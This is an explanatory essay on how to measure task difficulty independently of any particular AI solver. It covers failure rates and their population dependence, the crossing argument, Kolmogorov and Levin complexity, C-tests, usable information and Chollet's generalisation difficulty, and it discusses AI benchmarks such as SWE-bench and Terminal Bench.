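# Measuring how hard a task is independently of any particular AI system

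## What task difficulty is, and what it would mean for it not to depend on the solver

Task difficulty is a number or rank that expresses how hard a problem is to solve. Psychologists need such numbers to build tests of the right level. They matter in artificial intelligence because developers judge their systems mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems, usually scored by the percentage a system solves. Solving 80% of a set of hard problems is a different achievement from solving 80% of a set of easy ones, but the score alone doesn't show how hard the problems were. The usual evidence that they were hard is that earlier AI systems failed them. This is circular, because people also use the problems to judge the systems, and it leaves unclear what has improved when scores go up.

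The many attempts to avoid this circularity all have to start from a definition of difficulty, and the obvious definitions quickly run into problems.

### Tasks, solvers and success

A task is a problem with stated instructions and a rule that decides whether an attempt succeeds. An item is a task that forms one question in a test, and a task suite is the whole collection from which someone takes a measurement. A solver is whoever or whatever makes the attempt: a pupil, a dolphin, a chess program, a language model. Most solvers succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so the basic quantity is the success probability, the chance that a given solver satisfies the rule in one attempt under stated conditions. Difficulty is then a number attached to the task, such that success gets less likely as the number goes up. (Less likely for whom? The definition leaves that open, and most of the trouble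 starts there.)

A task's difficulty depends on the threshold for success. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2018), José Hernández-Orallo's paper on the theory of tasks, gives an example from animal research in which the solver sees two panels of dots and has to pick the one with fewer. A program that cannot count can still do this fairly well by sampling random points on each panel and picking the panel where fewer points land on black. It is right about 87% of the time with 100 points per panel, about 75% with ten, and 57.5% with one. Many animal studies set the threshold for success at 80%. The ten-point program fails by that standard but would pass at 70%, so the dot task has no definite difficulty until someone sets the threshold.

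### Size, computing cost and obstacles

Three other things make solvers fail more often, or take longer, and are easy to confuse with difficulty.

A task's size affects how often a solver fails it. If an exercise combines ten simple additions and is marked correct only when all ten answers are right, a solver that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of the time, though no sum has become harder. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) calls this amalgamation, describes it as a recurrent trick for making benchmarks harder, and rates a task's volume separately from the reasoning it requires. An employer would care about the extra failures, but they are evidence about the solver's reliability over a long job. Someone who reads them as evidence about its arithmetic will underestimate how well it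 adds.

The amount of computation a task takes is also a poor measure of its difficulty. Sorting a million names takes far more steps than sorting ten, but the same short procedure does both, and a solver that has the procedure finds neither hard. Hernández-Orallo counts a task's difficulty as the effort of finding an acceptable procedure, which is separate from the effort of running it. The length of the answer is a poor measure too. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes an environment that emits a patternless stream of symbols and rewards the solver for repeating each one. Writing down the correct sequence of actions would take as much room as the stream itself, yet "copy what you see" solves the task completely. In chess, by contrast, the rules fit on a page but the best play is very hard to find.

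Obstacles in the test environment can also cause failures. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on more than a year of writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents work through a computer's command line. Some agents fail there because they put a dollar sign in a field where the checker accepted only a bare number. Others exceed memory or time limits that the task's author didn't tell them about. One of Bercovich's own tasks, installing Windows XP inside an emulator, had a time limit of two hours. The installation alone takes 30 to 60 minutes, so with a limit of twenty minutes every solver would have failed, however able.

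The boundary between an obstacle and the difficulty being tested isn't always clear. Bercovich also describes GPT-5 opening a simple interactive text editor, failing to operate it and getting stuck. That is an obstacle if the test is meant to measure program repair, but it is the difficulty being tested if the test is meant to measure whether agents can use ordinary software. A measure of difficulty therefore depends on what the test is for.

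### Why the failure rate is a poor measure

The most common measure of difficulty is the share of solvers that fail. *DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026) applies it to software-repair tasks, dividing the number of AI agents that failed a task by the number that tried it.

Suppose a test item asks in how many ways dominoes can cover a board two squares wide and twelve long. In one year 90 of 100 models get it wrong, and two years later only 10 of 100 do. The wording, correct answer and marking haven't changed, but the item's difficulty, measured as the share of models that fail, has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. Anyone who rates the item by the later figure will conclude that the newer models are solving an easy problem, and will miss the progress that made it easy for them. Lee and colleagues note a similar change in real data: reported solve rates on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-reviewed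 software-repair tasks, rose from 33.2% in 2024 to 80.9% by early 2026. They accept that their difficulty levels hold for a particular population of agents and are not a population-independent property of the task.

The problem is milder with human test-takers. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that difficulty estimates from a population work well when the population is large and mostly static, but AI systems are few and constantly changing.

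The failure rate also doesn't reflect which models failed. Suppose half of a group of weak models fail one item, and half of a group of strong models fail another. The rates are equal, but the second item is almost certainly harder. For this reason, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reject average failure rates in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* and estimate model ability and item difficulty together. Failure rates also can't distinguish between items at the same end of the scale. Every item that no model has solved gets a failure rate of 100%, whether models are close to solving it or decades away.

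The ranking of tasks by failure rate is much more stable than the failure rates themselves. Lee and colleagues took the 125 agent configurations that had attempted all 500 tasks, split them into two groups in several ways, and ranked the tasks separately within each group. The rank correlation (where 1 means identical order) was 0.92 between earlier and later submissions, 0.89 between stronger and weaker agents, and 0.81 between agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, where the groups were small. So even when failure rates are a poor measure of how hard each task is, comparing them can still usually identify the harder of two tasks. However, all of these agents were built on language models, and all the tasks were software repairs.

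### Three kinds of independence

"Independent of the solver" can mean at least three things.

In the strictest sense, a measure is solver-free if no solver appears in its definition. Examples are the length of the shortest program that does the task and other measures of the search needed to find a solution. Even these measures involve a choice, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as the length of a program that translates one language into the other, as Hernández-Orallo (2026) concedes in *Artificiality's First Exam*. The paper therefore fixes one small language model as the machine on which all the programs run, so the resulting numbers depend on that model but not on the system under test.

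A measure of difficulty is human-referenced if the reference solvers are people. The best-known example is human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task. The rubric for the third version of Terminal Bench uses a cruder measure, excluding any task that an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days. Human-referenced measures avoid circularity because they don't use AI results, but they still depend on who the solvers are, how they were trained and what tools they have. A scale based on human effort may also be a poor guide to how hard tasks are for machines.

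A measure is population-invariant if it is calculated from AI results but is meant not to depend on which AI systems produced them, just as a bag of flour should weigh the same on any accurate kitchen scale. The Rasch model, in which success depends only on a solver's ability minus an item's difficulty, has this property if the data fit its assumptions, which they usually do only roughly. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) warns that difficulties estimated with such models change when the population changes, for instance when someone improves one of the agents.

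Researchers can test for invariance, but some tests are much stricter than others. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties on 21 benchmarks from the results of twelve models, then dropped one model at a time and estimated again. On every benchmark, the new difficulties correlated with the old at 0.97 or more on average. This suggests that the estimates don't depend much on any single model, but each new estimate still used eleven of the original twelve. Lee and colleagues used a stricter test for failure rates, comparing groups with no members in common. Neither test can establish whether the results would hold for a new type of system.

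### The crossing argument

No method of measuring difficulty can rank tasks correctly for every solver if solvers differ in which tasks they are more likely to solve. Suppose solver A usually succeeds at task x and usually fails at task y, and solver B does the reverse. Suppose also that each task has a difficulty number, d, and that a higher number is supposed to mean every solver is less likely to solve the task. Then d(x) must be lower than d(y) to be correct for A, but higher than d(y) to be correct for B.

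A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers correctly every time but can't identify a dog in a photograph. A five-year-old can name the dog at once but can't do the multiplication. The photograph is harder for the calculator and the multiplication is harder for the child, and there is no further fact about which task is harder regardless of the solver.

People and language models also differ in which tasks are harder for them, even though both can attempt the same tasks, whereas a calculator cannot take in a photograph at all. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the small chores that behavioural economists use to make experimental subjects work. The models scored 100% on addition, which economists regard as demanding, but had trouble with less demanding visual chores such as counting zeros. Bercovich similarly observes that agents can cross-reference a million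 lines of logs in seconds and then stall on a menu that any office worker could use.

*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) is the most careful comparison. People and three recent AI models were given 100 puzzles from five families, all simple enough for both to solve reliably. The study therefore compared effort instead of success rates, using response time for people and the amount of text generated while reasoning for models. Arithmetic puzzles (reach 24 from four given numbers) were on average the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. Across all 100 puzzles, the human and model difficulty rankings were negatively correlated (−0.51 to −0.32), but within a single family they were positively correlated (0.59 to 0.72). Effort is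 only a stand-in for success probability, and seconds and tokens may not be comparable stand-ins, but the difference in units seems unlikely to explain all of a reversal this large.

Crossing also happens among solvers of one kind. Psychometricians use the term invariant item ordering for the case where items keep the same order of difficulty at every level of the attribute being measured. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2021) report in *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research* that whole sets of items rarely have this property. It did not hold in their own example, a 15-item questionnaire about climbing stairs that 759 patients filled in. For AI models, Sun and colleagues counted how often a single model did worse on the easier of two items than on the harder one, using the combined results of all the models to decide which was easier. The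 share of such inversions ranged from about 6% on some benchmarks to 29% on a set of logic puzzles. Some of these inversions must be due to luck, since each model had only a few attempts at an item and on some benchmarks just one, so the counts don't measure how much real crossing there is.

### What survives

The crossing argument rules out one number that orders all tasks correctly for all solvers. It leaves two more modest things standing.

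One way to define difficulty is to order tasks for a stated class of solvers. "Harder for language-model agents that repair software" makes sense, and the correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 suggest that this order is also fairly stable. "Harder" on its own makes sense only if a class is understood. The drawback is that the order may fail without warning for a solver outside the class. New AI systems may fall outside it, and they are often the ones people most want to know about.

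The other approach is to give each task several numbers. Suppose the multiplication demands arithmetic at level 5 and vision at level 0, and the photograph demands arithmetic at level 0 and vision at level 2. The calculator has abilities 5 and 0, and the child has 1 and 3. If a solver succeeds when it meets every demand, this correctly predicts that the calculator can do only the multiplication and the child only the photograph. Zhou and colleagues apply this idea with 18 separate demand scales. A forum post of May 2026 on forecasting, *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, proposes recording a set of attributes for each task, including labour cost and what someone would pay for a solution. But several numbers do not give a single ranking, so neither of the two tasks is now harder than the other. The post also acknowledges that people have a feel for how long jobs take but not for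 a description in eight dimensions.

Some people doubt that even the ordinary human notion of difficulty has a common unit. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a 2025 forum essay, notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and asks whether Amundsen's feat was therefore three-fifths as hard. This is a good objection to a single scale for all tasks, but a much weaker one to a scale for, say, programming tasks.

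### Five requirements

An ideal measure of difficulty, one that could do everything people now ask of failure rates, would meet five requirements.

1. It needs no particular solver. Two people with the same task and the same method get the same number, even if they have access to different AI systems or different volunteers.
2. Someone can obtain it before any AI system succeeds at the task. Without this it is useless for forecasting, and Hernández-Orallo makes the point that measures based on a population of solvers cannot anticipate the difficulty of an item that is still unsolved.
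3. It orders tasks alike for different solvers, so that the task with the higher number is the one each of them is less likely to solve.
4. Equal steps have equal meaning. Failure rates do badly here. When a rate goes from 50% to 59%, the odds of success fall by less than a third. When it goes from 90% to 99%, the same nine points, they fall to an eleventh of what they were.
5. It stays fixed over the years. A task rated 7 in 2026 is still rated 7 in 2030, whatever has happened to AI in between.

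The crossing argument shows that no measure can satisfy the third requirement for all solvers at once, so in practice the requirement has to specify a class of solvers. It is still worth keeping, because it is the only one of the five that ties the number to anybody's success. Without it, the number of letters in a task's instructions would qualify as a measure of difficulty, since it meets the other four perfectly. Price is a more realistic example. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, each listed with what a client paid for it. Those prices are recorded before any AI system attempts the work, and they will not change. But according to *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, they had surprisingly little to do with how hard the jobs were.

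## Difficulty as the search needed to find a solution

A task's solution is a better guide to its difficulty than the price of the job, which doesn't depend on who attempts it but also has little to do with who succeeds. A solver that tries short candidates first will soon reach a short solution, but it must try an enormous number of shorter candidates before reaching a long one. Mathematicians make this exact by treating a solution as a computer program and measuring how long the program is, how long it runs, and how much work a blind search would take to find it.

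### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. If $L(x)$ is the length of a program $x$ and $U$ is the computer that runs it, the complexity of an object $y$ is

$$K_U(y) = \min\{L(x) : U(x) = y\}.$$

A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list itself can print them.

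No program can compute the complexity of every object, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. Then a slightly longer program, of 11,000 bits, could use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. But because an 11,000-bit program printed that string, its complexity is at most 11,000 bits, so the 10,000-bit program can't exist. In practice, anyone who finds a program that prints an object has an upper limit on its complexity. To show that no shorter program prints it, they may have to wait for programs that never finish, and there is no general way to tell which ones those are.

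Even if it were computable, Kolmogorov complexity would be a poor measure of difficulty because it leaves out running time. For example, a very short program can find the prime factors of any 300-digit number by trying every possible divisor in turn. Measured by program length, the task is easy, but the program could run for longer than the age of the universe.

As the examples of the copied stream and chess showed, the length of a task's description can overstate or understate its difficulty. Hernández-Orallo uses "complexity" for a problem's statement and its solution, and "difficulty" for the process of getting from the statement to the solution.

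### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method of search that takes account of both length and running time. All it needs is a way to check whether a candidate works. The version in Hernández-Orallo's *Stochastic Tasks* (2015) runs in phases, numbered from 1:

1. In phase $i$, run every program of up to $i$ bits. A program of length $L$ gets $2^{i-L}$ steps, so short programs get a lot of time and long ones very little.
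2. If one of them solves the task, stop.
3. Otherwise go on to phase $i+1$, which gives each of the earlier programs twice as long and lets in programs one bit longer.

A program that would run for ever does no harm, because the search always cuts it off. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs but halves the time each one gets, and in a code where no program is the beginning of another, the whole of phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps. A program of $L$ bits that needs $T$ steps first gets enough time in phase $L + \log_2 T$, rounded up. The Levin complexity of a task, written $Kt$, is the smallest value of this sum among all the programs that solve it:

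$$Kt = \min\,(L + \log_2 T).$$

Suppose that only two programs solve a task. One is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 ($2^{10}$) steps, so it scores $20 + 10 = 30$. The other is 12 bits long and runs for $2^{22}$ steps, about four million, so it scores $12 + 22 = 34$. The task's difficulty is the smaller score, 30. In phase 30 the longer program gets the 1,024 steps it needs, while the shorter one gets $2^{18}$, a sixteenth of what it needs, and still does not finish. The search ends after about $2^{30}$ steps, which takes roughly a second on a machine that does a billion steps a second. Kolmogorov complexity would instead be based on the 12-bit program because it is shorter, but this search would have reached that program only after sixteen times as much work.

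Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Levin complexity is computable, at least when a computer can check solutions. Once someone has a program that scores 34, any better one must have fewer than 34 bits and finish within a known number of steps. That leaves finitely many programs to run, each with a step limit. But the computation can be impractically long, taking the same machine about 37 years for a task with a score of 60.

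### Grading letter series

The first intelligence test to use such a measure was the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo had developed by 2000. It consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, and the grade of each series, $h$, is its Levin complexity. Hernández-Orallo's *C-tests revisited* (2015) gives examples. The series a, d, g, j has grade 9, and the next letter is m, since each letter is three places after the last. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has grade 12. It interleaves a sequence that goes backwards through the alphabet with one that goes forwards two letters at a time, so the next letter is g. The series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has grade 14, and few people will see at once why the next letter is d.

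In preliminary experiments, people solved fewer of the series as the grade went up, and those who did well also tended to do well on an IQ test. This is evidence that a number calculated without human results can predict human results. However, letter series are about the most favourable case, because everyone who sat the test knew the alphabet, and because the rule that generates a series is also its solution, so nobody had to choose which one's complexity to measure.

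Grading also took a lot of computation. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) quotes the designers of a rival test, who objected that grading a program of 15 symbols had taken more than two trillion program runs and that grading longer programs would be infeasible. Hernández-Orallo replies that the test's designers do this computation only once, before anyone sits the test, and that psychometricians already put most of their effort into preparing good items. That is a fair answer for letter series, but it doesn't help with tasks whose solutions are ten times as long, because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

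Some researchers still take this approach. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, proposes a "human-agnostic" test of frontier AI models, based on the mathematics of randomness and optimal inference instead of human-centred questions.

### From the task to the policy

When other researchers extended the idea from letter series to interactive tasks, they weighted each environment by its own complexity, so that every extra bit in its description halved its weight. Hernández-Orallo argues that this generalised the wrong thing. In an interactive task the solution is a policy, a program that decides what the solver does in response to what it observes, and a complicated environment may have a very simple policy that does well. Difficulty should therefore be the length of the shortest acceptable policy. If $R(\pi,\mu)$ is the average score, between 0 and 1, that policy $\pi$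 gets on task $\mu$, and $\epsilon$ is the shortfall that the tester will tolerate, then

$$\text{difficulty}(\mu) = \min\{L(\pi) : R(\pi,\mu) \ge 1-\epsilon\}.$$

It follows that no program can solve a task whose difficulty is greater than the program's length. An 80-bit program cannot solve a task of difficulty 90, for example, because any task it solves has a difficulty of at most 80. Measures rarely guarantee something about every solver, but this guarantee is weak for today's systems. A language model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each is a program of at least 16 billion bits, so the theorem does not rule out any task that anyone would put in a test. The guarantee also disappears once running time counts towards difficulty, because a very short program may solve a very difficult task if it can run long enough.

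The number of acceptable policies matters as well as the length of the shortest one. If a thousand 30-bit policies work, a search should find one sooner than if only one does. Hernández-Orallo therefore also considers a formula that adds up all the acceptable policies, with much more weight on the short ones. Under this formula, a task with a single acceptable policy of 30 bits still has difficulty 30, but a task with 1,024 such policies has difficulty 25.

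*Stochastic Tasks* puts the pieces together. There, Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find an acceptable policy and to verify that it is acceptable. Verification matters when luck affects the score, because one success doesn't show that a policy usually succeeds. The number of trials needed is roughly

$$B = \frac{z^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}{(R + \epsilon - r^*)^2},$$

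where $r^*$ is the best average score that any policy can achieve and $z$ depends on how confident the tester wants to be (1.96 for 95%). The denominator is small when a policy only just meets the standard, so borderline policies take many trials to confirm. The full difficulty is the smallest value of $L + \log_2 S + \log_2 B$, where $S$ is the number of steps a policy takes per trial.

This can change which program sets the difficulty. Suppose the two programs from the earlier example are run on a task that involves some luck, where a perfect score is possible and the tester accepts a success rate of 80%.

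| | 20-bit program | 12-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per trial | $2^{10}$ | $2^{22}$ |
| Length plus log of steps | 30 | 34 |
| Success rate | 85% | 95% |
| Trials needed to verify it | about 196 | about 8 |
| Difficulty including verification | 37.6 | 37.0 |

The 20-bit program is still quicker to find, but its success rate is so near the threshold that confirming it takes about 24 times as many trials. The slow, reliable program now gives the lower total.

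### The trouble with single questions

All of this works for tasks with many instances, such as "add two numbers", but a benchmark item is usually a single question, which has a very simple solution that just prints the answer. If the answer is yes or no, a program of a few bits is enough, even if the question is whether a famous conjecture is true. Hernández-Orallo accepts that difficulty makes no sense for one instance, or a handful, because a solver can use a memorised table of answers.

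*Stochastic Tasks* addresses this by defining an instance's difficulty relative to a larger task. For each level of tolerance, from very strict to very lax, it considers the policies that do the larger task to that standard and take the least search to find. The instance's difficulty is the least search needed to find one of these policies that gets the instance right. In an addition test where many of the sums include a zero, a lax standard might admit the policy "return the number that isn't zero", which handles 30 + 0. Of these policies, only a general method of addition handles 3,847 + 2,916, so that sum is harder. A policy that had memorised the answer to 3,847 + 2,916 wouldn't count, because it doesn't help with the rest of the task.

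This approach makes an item's difficulty depend on which larger task it is treated as part of. The division 13,528 ÷ 13,528 is easy if the larger task is "divide a number by itself". If the task is division in general, it is easy only for someone who notices the shortcut, and a standard procedure may take more steps on it than on 1,252 ÷ 626. Looking at the features of the item itself, as people do when they rate a task's demands, does not avoid this problem. Hernández-Orallo considers whether 13,528 ÷ 13,528 is easy because it is so regular, but points out that 13,528 raised to the power 13,528 is just as regular and no easier than any other power. The larger task is much less obvious for a bug report or a question about constitutional law than for arithmetic, and different choices would give different difficulty scores.

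### The choice of machine

Switching to another machine or programming language changes program lengths by a limited amount. This change is negligible for objects with a complexity of many millions of bits. But testers can only calculate Levin complexity for tasks that score a few dozen bits, and for those tasks the change may be larger than the score.

Suppose that task $x$ scores 25 and task $y$ scores 30 on one machine. A second machine has a built-in instruction for reversing a list, which $y$ requires, so on that machine $y$ scores only 18 while $x$ scores 27. The order of difficulty is now reversed. A translator from one machine's language to another's may well take hundreds of bits, so the theorem that limits the shift in scores doesn't prevent such reversals among tasks with scores this low. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the theorem gives stability only for values that are not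 very small, and adds that the way programs are written as bits also matters. Every extra bit doubles the search time, so a shift of ten bits turns a one-second search into one of about 17 minutes.

Every unit of measurement rests on a convention, so I think testers can measure difficulty consistently by agreeing on a machine and keeping to it. Two people with the same task would then get the same number, and the number would never change. But agreement on a machine can't make the resulting order of tasks match the order in which real solvers find them hard. For that, the machine's built-in instructions have to resemble what the solvers already know how to do.

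### Solvers that already know something

Unlike real solvers, Levin's search starts with no built-in knowledge. Many animals can pick the board with more peanuts without any training, because their ancestors faced similar choices for millions of years. Hernández-Orallo cites this as an innate behaviour, and notes that most AI applications are likewise built in advance for their task. Levin's search would have to discover how to see and how to compare quantities before it could do as well.

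When tasks draw on different amounts of knowledge, the length of a search from nothing is a bad guide to who will succeed at them. Even if each character carries only two bits of information, a one-line software fix of 40 characters is 80 bits long. Searching through $2^{80}$ candidates at a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years, but programmers make such fixes in minutes. Translation from English to Spanish would take an even longer search, because a program for it has to contain or acquire two vocabularies, yet a bilingual child can translate a simple sentence. An adult may fail to solve a letter series whose solution is far shorter than either of these.

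The search can do somewhat better than this suggests, because the programs it tries include programs that learn. If a task supplies examples or feedback, a short policy such as "learn from the examples" may be enough, and the search can find that policy instead of the finished skill. This works only if the task supplies what the program needs to learn from, and a bug report, for instance, doesn't include the examples needed to learn programming.

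A better reply is to make difficulty conditional on background knowledge. The conditional complexity of a solution is the length of the shortest program that produces it when the program can consult some stated body of information, $k$, whose own length is not counted. Suppose $k$ contains the faulty program, which has about 1,000 lines, and a list of 32 common repairs, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Specifying the fix now takes about ten bits for the line and five for the repair. These 15 bits correspond to 32,768 candidates, which a computer can test quickly. This measure also reflects much more closely what makes the bug hard for a programmer, who has to find the right line and recognise what is wrong with it.

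Conditional difficulty can still be independent of the system under test if the tester writes $k$ down beforehand. But nobody can write down everything a programmer knows, let alone everything a language model has learned from its training text. A tester who leaves out something important will rate routine tasks as nearly impossible, and one who puts in too much may include the answers, which reduces the measured difficulty to almost nothing. Using a model's own parameters as $k$ would avoid having to list its knowledge, but the measure would then depend on that model. François Chollet's generalisation difficulty, which compares a solution with what the training material already provides, is a conditional measure of this kind.

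### Complexity classes and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computational complexity theory also describes difficulty without reference to any particular solver. It sorts families of problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the families of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can decide in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. These classes don't grade the individual problems in a family, because for any single input there is a fast program that prints the right answer. The theory also concerns the computation needed to run a procedure, whereas Levin's measure includes the computation needed to find one.

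The standard example of a hard family is 3-SAT. Each input is a logical formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)", usually much longer, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes it true. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ choices to try. But a formula with a million variables is trivial if the word "not" never appears in it, since setting every variable to true satisfies it. Knowing that a task is a 3-SAT problem therefore gives very little information about how hard it is.

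Theorists also can't prove most of the claims they would like to make about hardness, so they assume them. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c$ greater than zero. A stronger version, SETH, held that for formulas with longer clauses no algorithm could do substantially better than trying all $2^n$ choices. Researchers derived many other results from the two hypotheses, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. If ETH were true, for example, the obvious way to find $k$ mutually connected points in a large network would be essentially the best one.

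Both hypotheses were shown to be false in October 2026. OpenAI announced an algorithm whose running time, apart from a less important factor, is $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. As $n$ grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of a similar algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Within about a month, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

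Anyone who had rated the network problem as hard because of ETH lost that reason. The rating may still be right, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity. The new algorithm also doesn't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The refutation overturned a claim about how a family of problems behaves in the limit, but it made no formula that anyone could write down easier to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every choice. Even in the version with the better bound, the input must have at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

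Levin complexity doesn't depend on a conjecture of this kind. Once the machine and the standard of success are fixed, a formula's score is a definite number that no discovery can change. For any task of realistic size, however, people know only the score of the best program found so far, which is an upper limit on the true score. A task that appears to score 300 may have an undiscovered solution that scores 90.

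## Difficulty as the information a solver lacks

A solver that already knows most of what a task requires has far less to find than Levin's search, which starts from nothing. Several researchers have tried to measure only the information the solver lacks. Their results are also in bits, but they depend on which solver is considered. It may be a family of trained models, an imaginary learner that has seen only the training data, or a single agent stuck partway through a job.

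### What a model can get from the question

Encrypting a film review doesn't change how much information, in Claude Shannon's sense, the text contains about whether the critic liked the film. A reader with unlimited computing time could recover all of it, but a language model trained on encrypted reviews will do much worse than one trained on plain ones. Xu and colleagues put this difference into mathematical form in 2019, and *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) builds on it. Usable information is how much an input helps a given family of models predict the answer. A dataset is harder for that family when its inputs contain less usable information.

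To measure it, Ethayarajh and colleagues train the same model twice. One copy trains on the inputs and their correct answers. The other gets the correct answers with blank inputs, so all it can learn is how common each answer is. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the usable information is

$$\log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y \mid \text{blank}),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ comes from the copy that reads the input and $p(y \mid \text{blank})$ from the copy that doesn't.

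Suppose half of all reviews are favourable, so a model gives "favourable" a probability of 0.5 without seeing the review. If a favourable review raises this to 0.95, it supplies $\log_2(0.95/0.5)$, or about 0.93 bits. A sarcastic favourable review might lower the probability to 0.25, supplying −1 bit, which means the model's prediction would have been better without it. The average of these values over a test set is the dataset's usable information.

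Ethayarajh and colleagues compared three datasets using BERT, Google's 2018 language model. SNLI and MultiNLI both ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical. SNLI was the easiest for BERT. MultiNLI was harder, as expected given its wider range of genres, and CoLA seemed harder still. In all three, BERT began to give wrong answers when an item supplied less than roughly half a bit of information about the answer. This suggests that a bit means something similar across datasets, unlike the percentage of correct answers, which isn't comparable when the datasets offer different numbers of possible answers.

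The comparison is flawed, though, because the number of possible answers limits how much information the inputs can supply. SNLI's inputs gave BERT about 1.2 bits each on average, out of a possible 1.58 for three equally common answers. A dataset with two answers can supply at most 1 bit per item on average, so it would count as harder than SNLI even if BERT got every item right. The uncertainty that remains after the model reads the input would be a fairer measure of difficulty than the amount the input removes.

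Usable information is more convincing as a way to find out why a dataset is easy. When Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled the words in SNLI's sentences, the information usable by BERT fell by less than a tenth of a bit. When they removed the first sentence of each pair, the second still supplied about half of the original information, although nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues in their wording. These clues are part of why SNLI was easy for BERT, so the score is a poor measure of how hard it is to draw inferences.

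Low scores need the same caution, because a mislabeled item can look hard. One of the ten hardest items in SNLI, at −7.9 bits, pairs a description of a woman laughing with the sentence "The woman is not laughing." The official answer is that the sentence follows from the description, which is wrong, and BERT's answer was right.

The scores depend partly on the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared four small language models. On SNLI, any two models' scores for individual items correlated at more than 0.80, and items on which human annotators agreed tended to be easier for BERT too. On CoLA, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65. The scores also changed with the length of training. By the tenth pass through the SNLI data, every model's usable information had fallen to its lowest level while its accuracy had barely dropped, because the models had become less sure of answers they still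 got right.

Choosing a broader family of models doesn't remove this dependence, because hardly anything is difficult for a solver without limits. If the family includes every possible function, usable information becomes Shannon information, and an encrypted review is as easy as a plain one. Every sum and chess problem also becomes easy, because the question fully determines the answer.

The method also needs a list of possible answers with a probability for each. Ethayarajh and colleagues left open-ended text to future work, and an agent repairing software can succeed in too many ways to list. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) uses the item scores for another purpose, shrinking large training sets.

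### What the training data leaves out

Another approach measures how much information a solver needs beyond its training examples. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives an example with points on a line, each labelled true or false. The training points are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true), and one of the shortest rules that fit them is "true if above zero". But a new point at −0.1 is true, and the rule labels it false. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

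Chollet's generalisation difficulty measures how far apart two such programs are. Let $\mathit{Train}$ be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and $\mathit{Test}$ the shortest that does well enough on the test. Then

$$\text{generalisation difficulty} = \frac{K(\mathit{Test} \mid \mathit{Train})}{K(\mathit{Test})},$$

where $K(\mathit{Test} \mid \mathit{Train})$ is the number of bits needed to produce $\mathit{Test}$ from $\mathit{Train}$. If $\mathit{Test}$ is 200 bits long and takes 50 bits to produce from $\mathit{Train}$, the difficulty is 0.25. If the rule that fits the training examples already passes the test, it is zero. Because the result is a fraction, a task with a 2,000-bit solution and 500 missing bits also scores 0.25, although a solver has to find ten times as much.

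This formula leaves out what the solver knew before training. Chollet therefore adds a "developer-aware" version, in which the missing part can also be constructed using the system's initial state, including everything its developers built in. A task then has almost no difficulty for a system that could already do it at the start. This version is closer to what people mean by a task being hard for a system, but it depends on the system as well as the task.

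Nobody can compute either version exactly, since both rely on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet's own benchmark, the ARC series of abstract puzzles, doesn't use the formula. As Hernández-Orallo points out, people designed most of its items by hand and set their difficulty by human performance.

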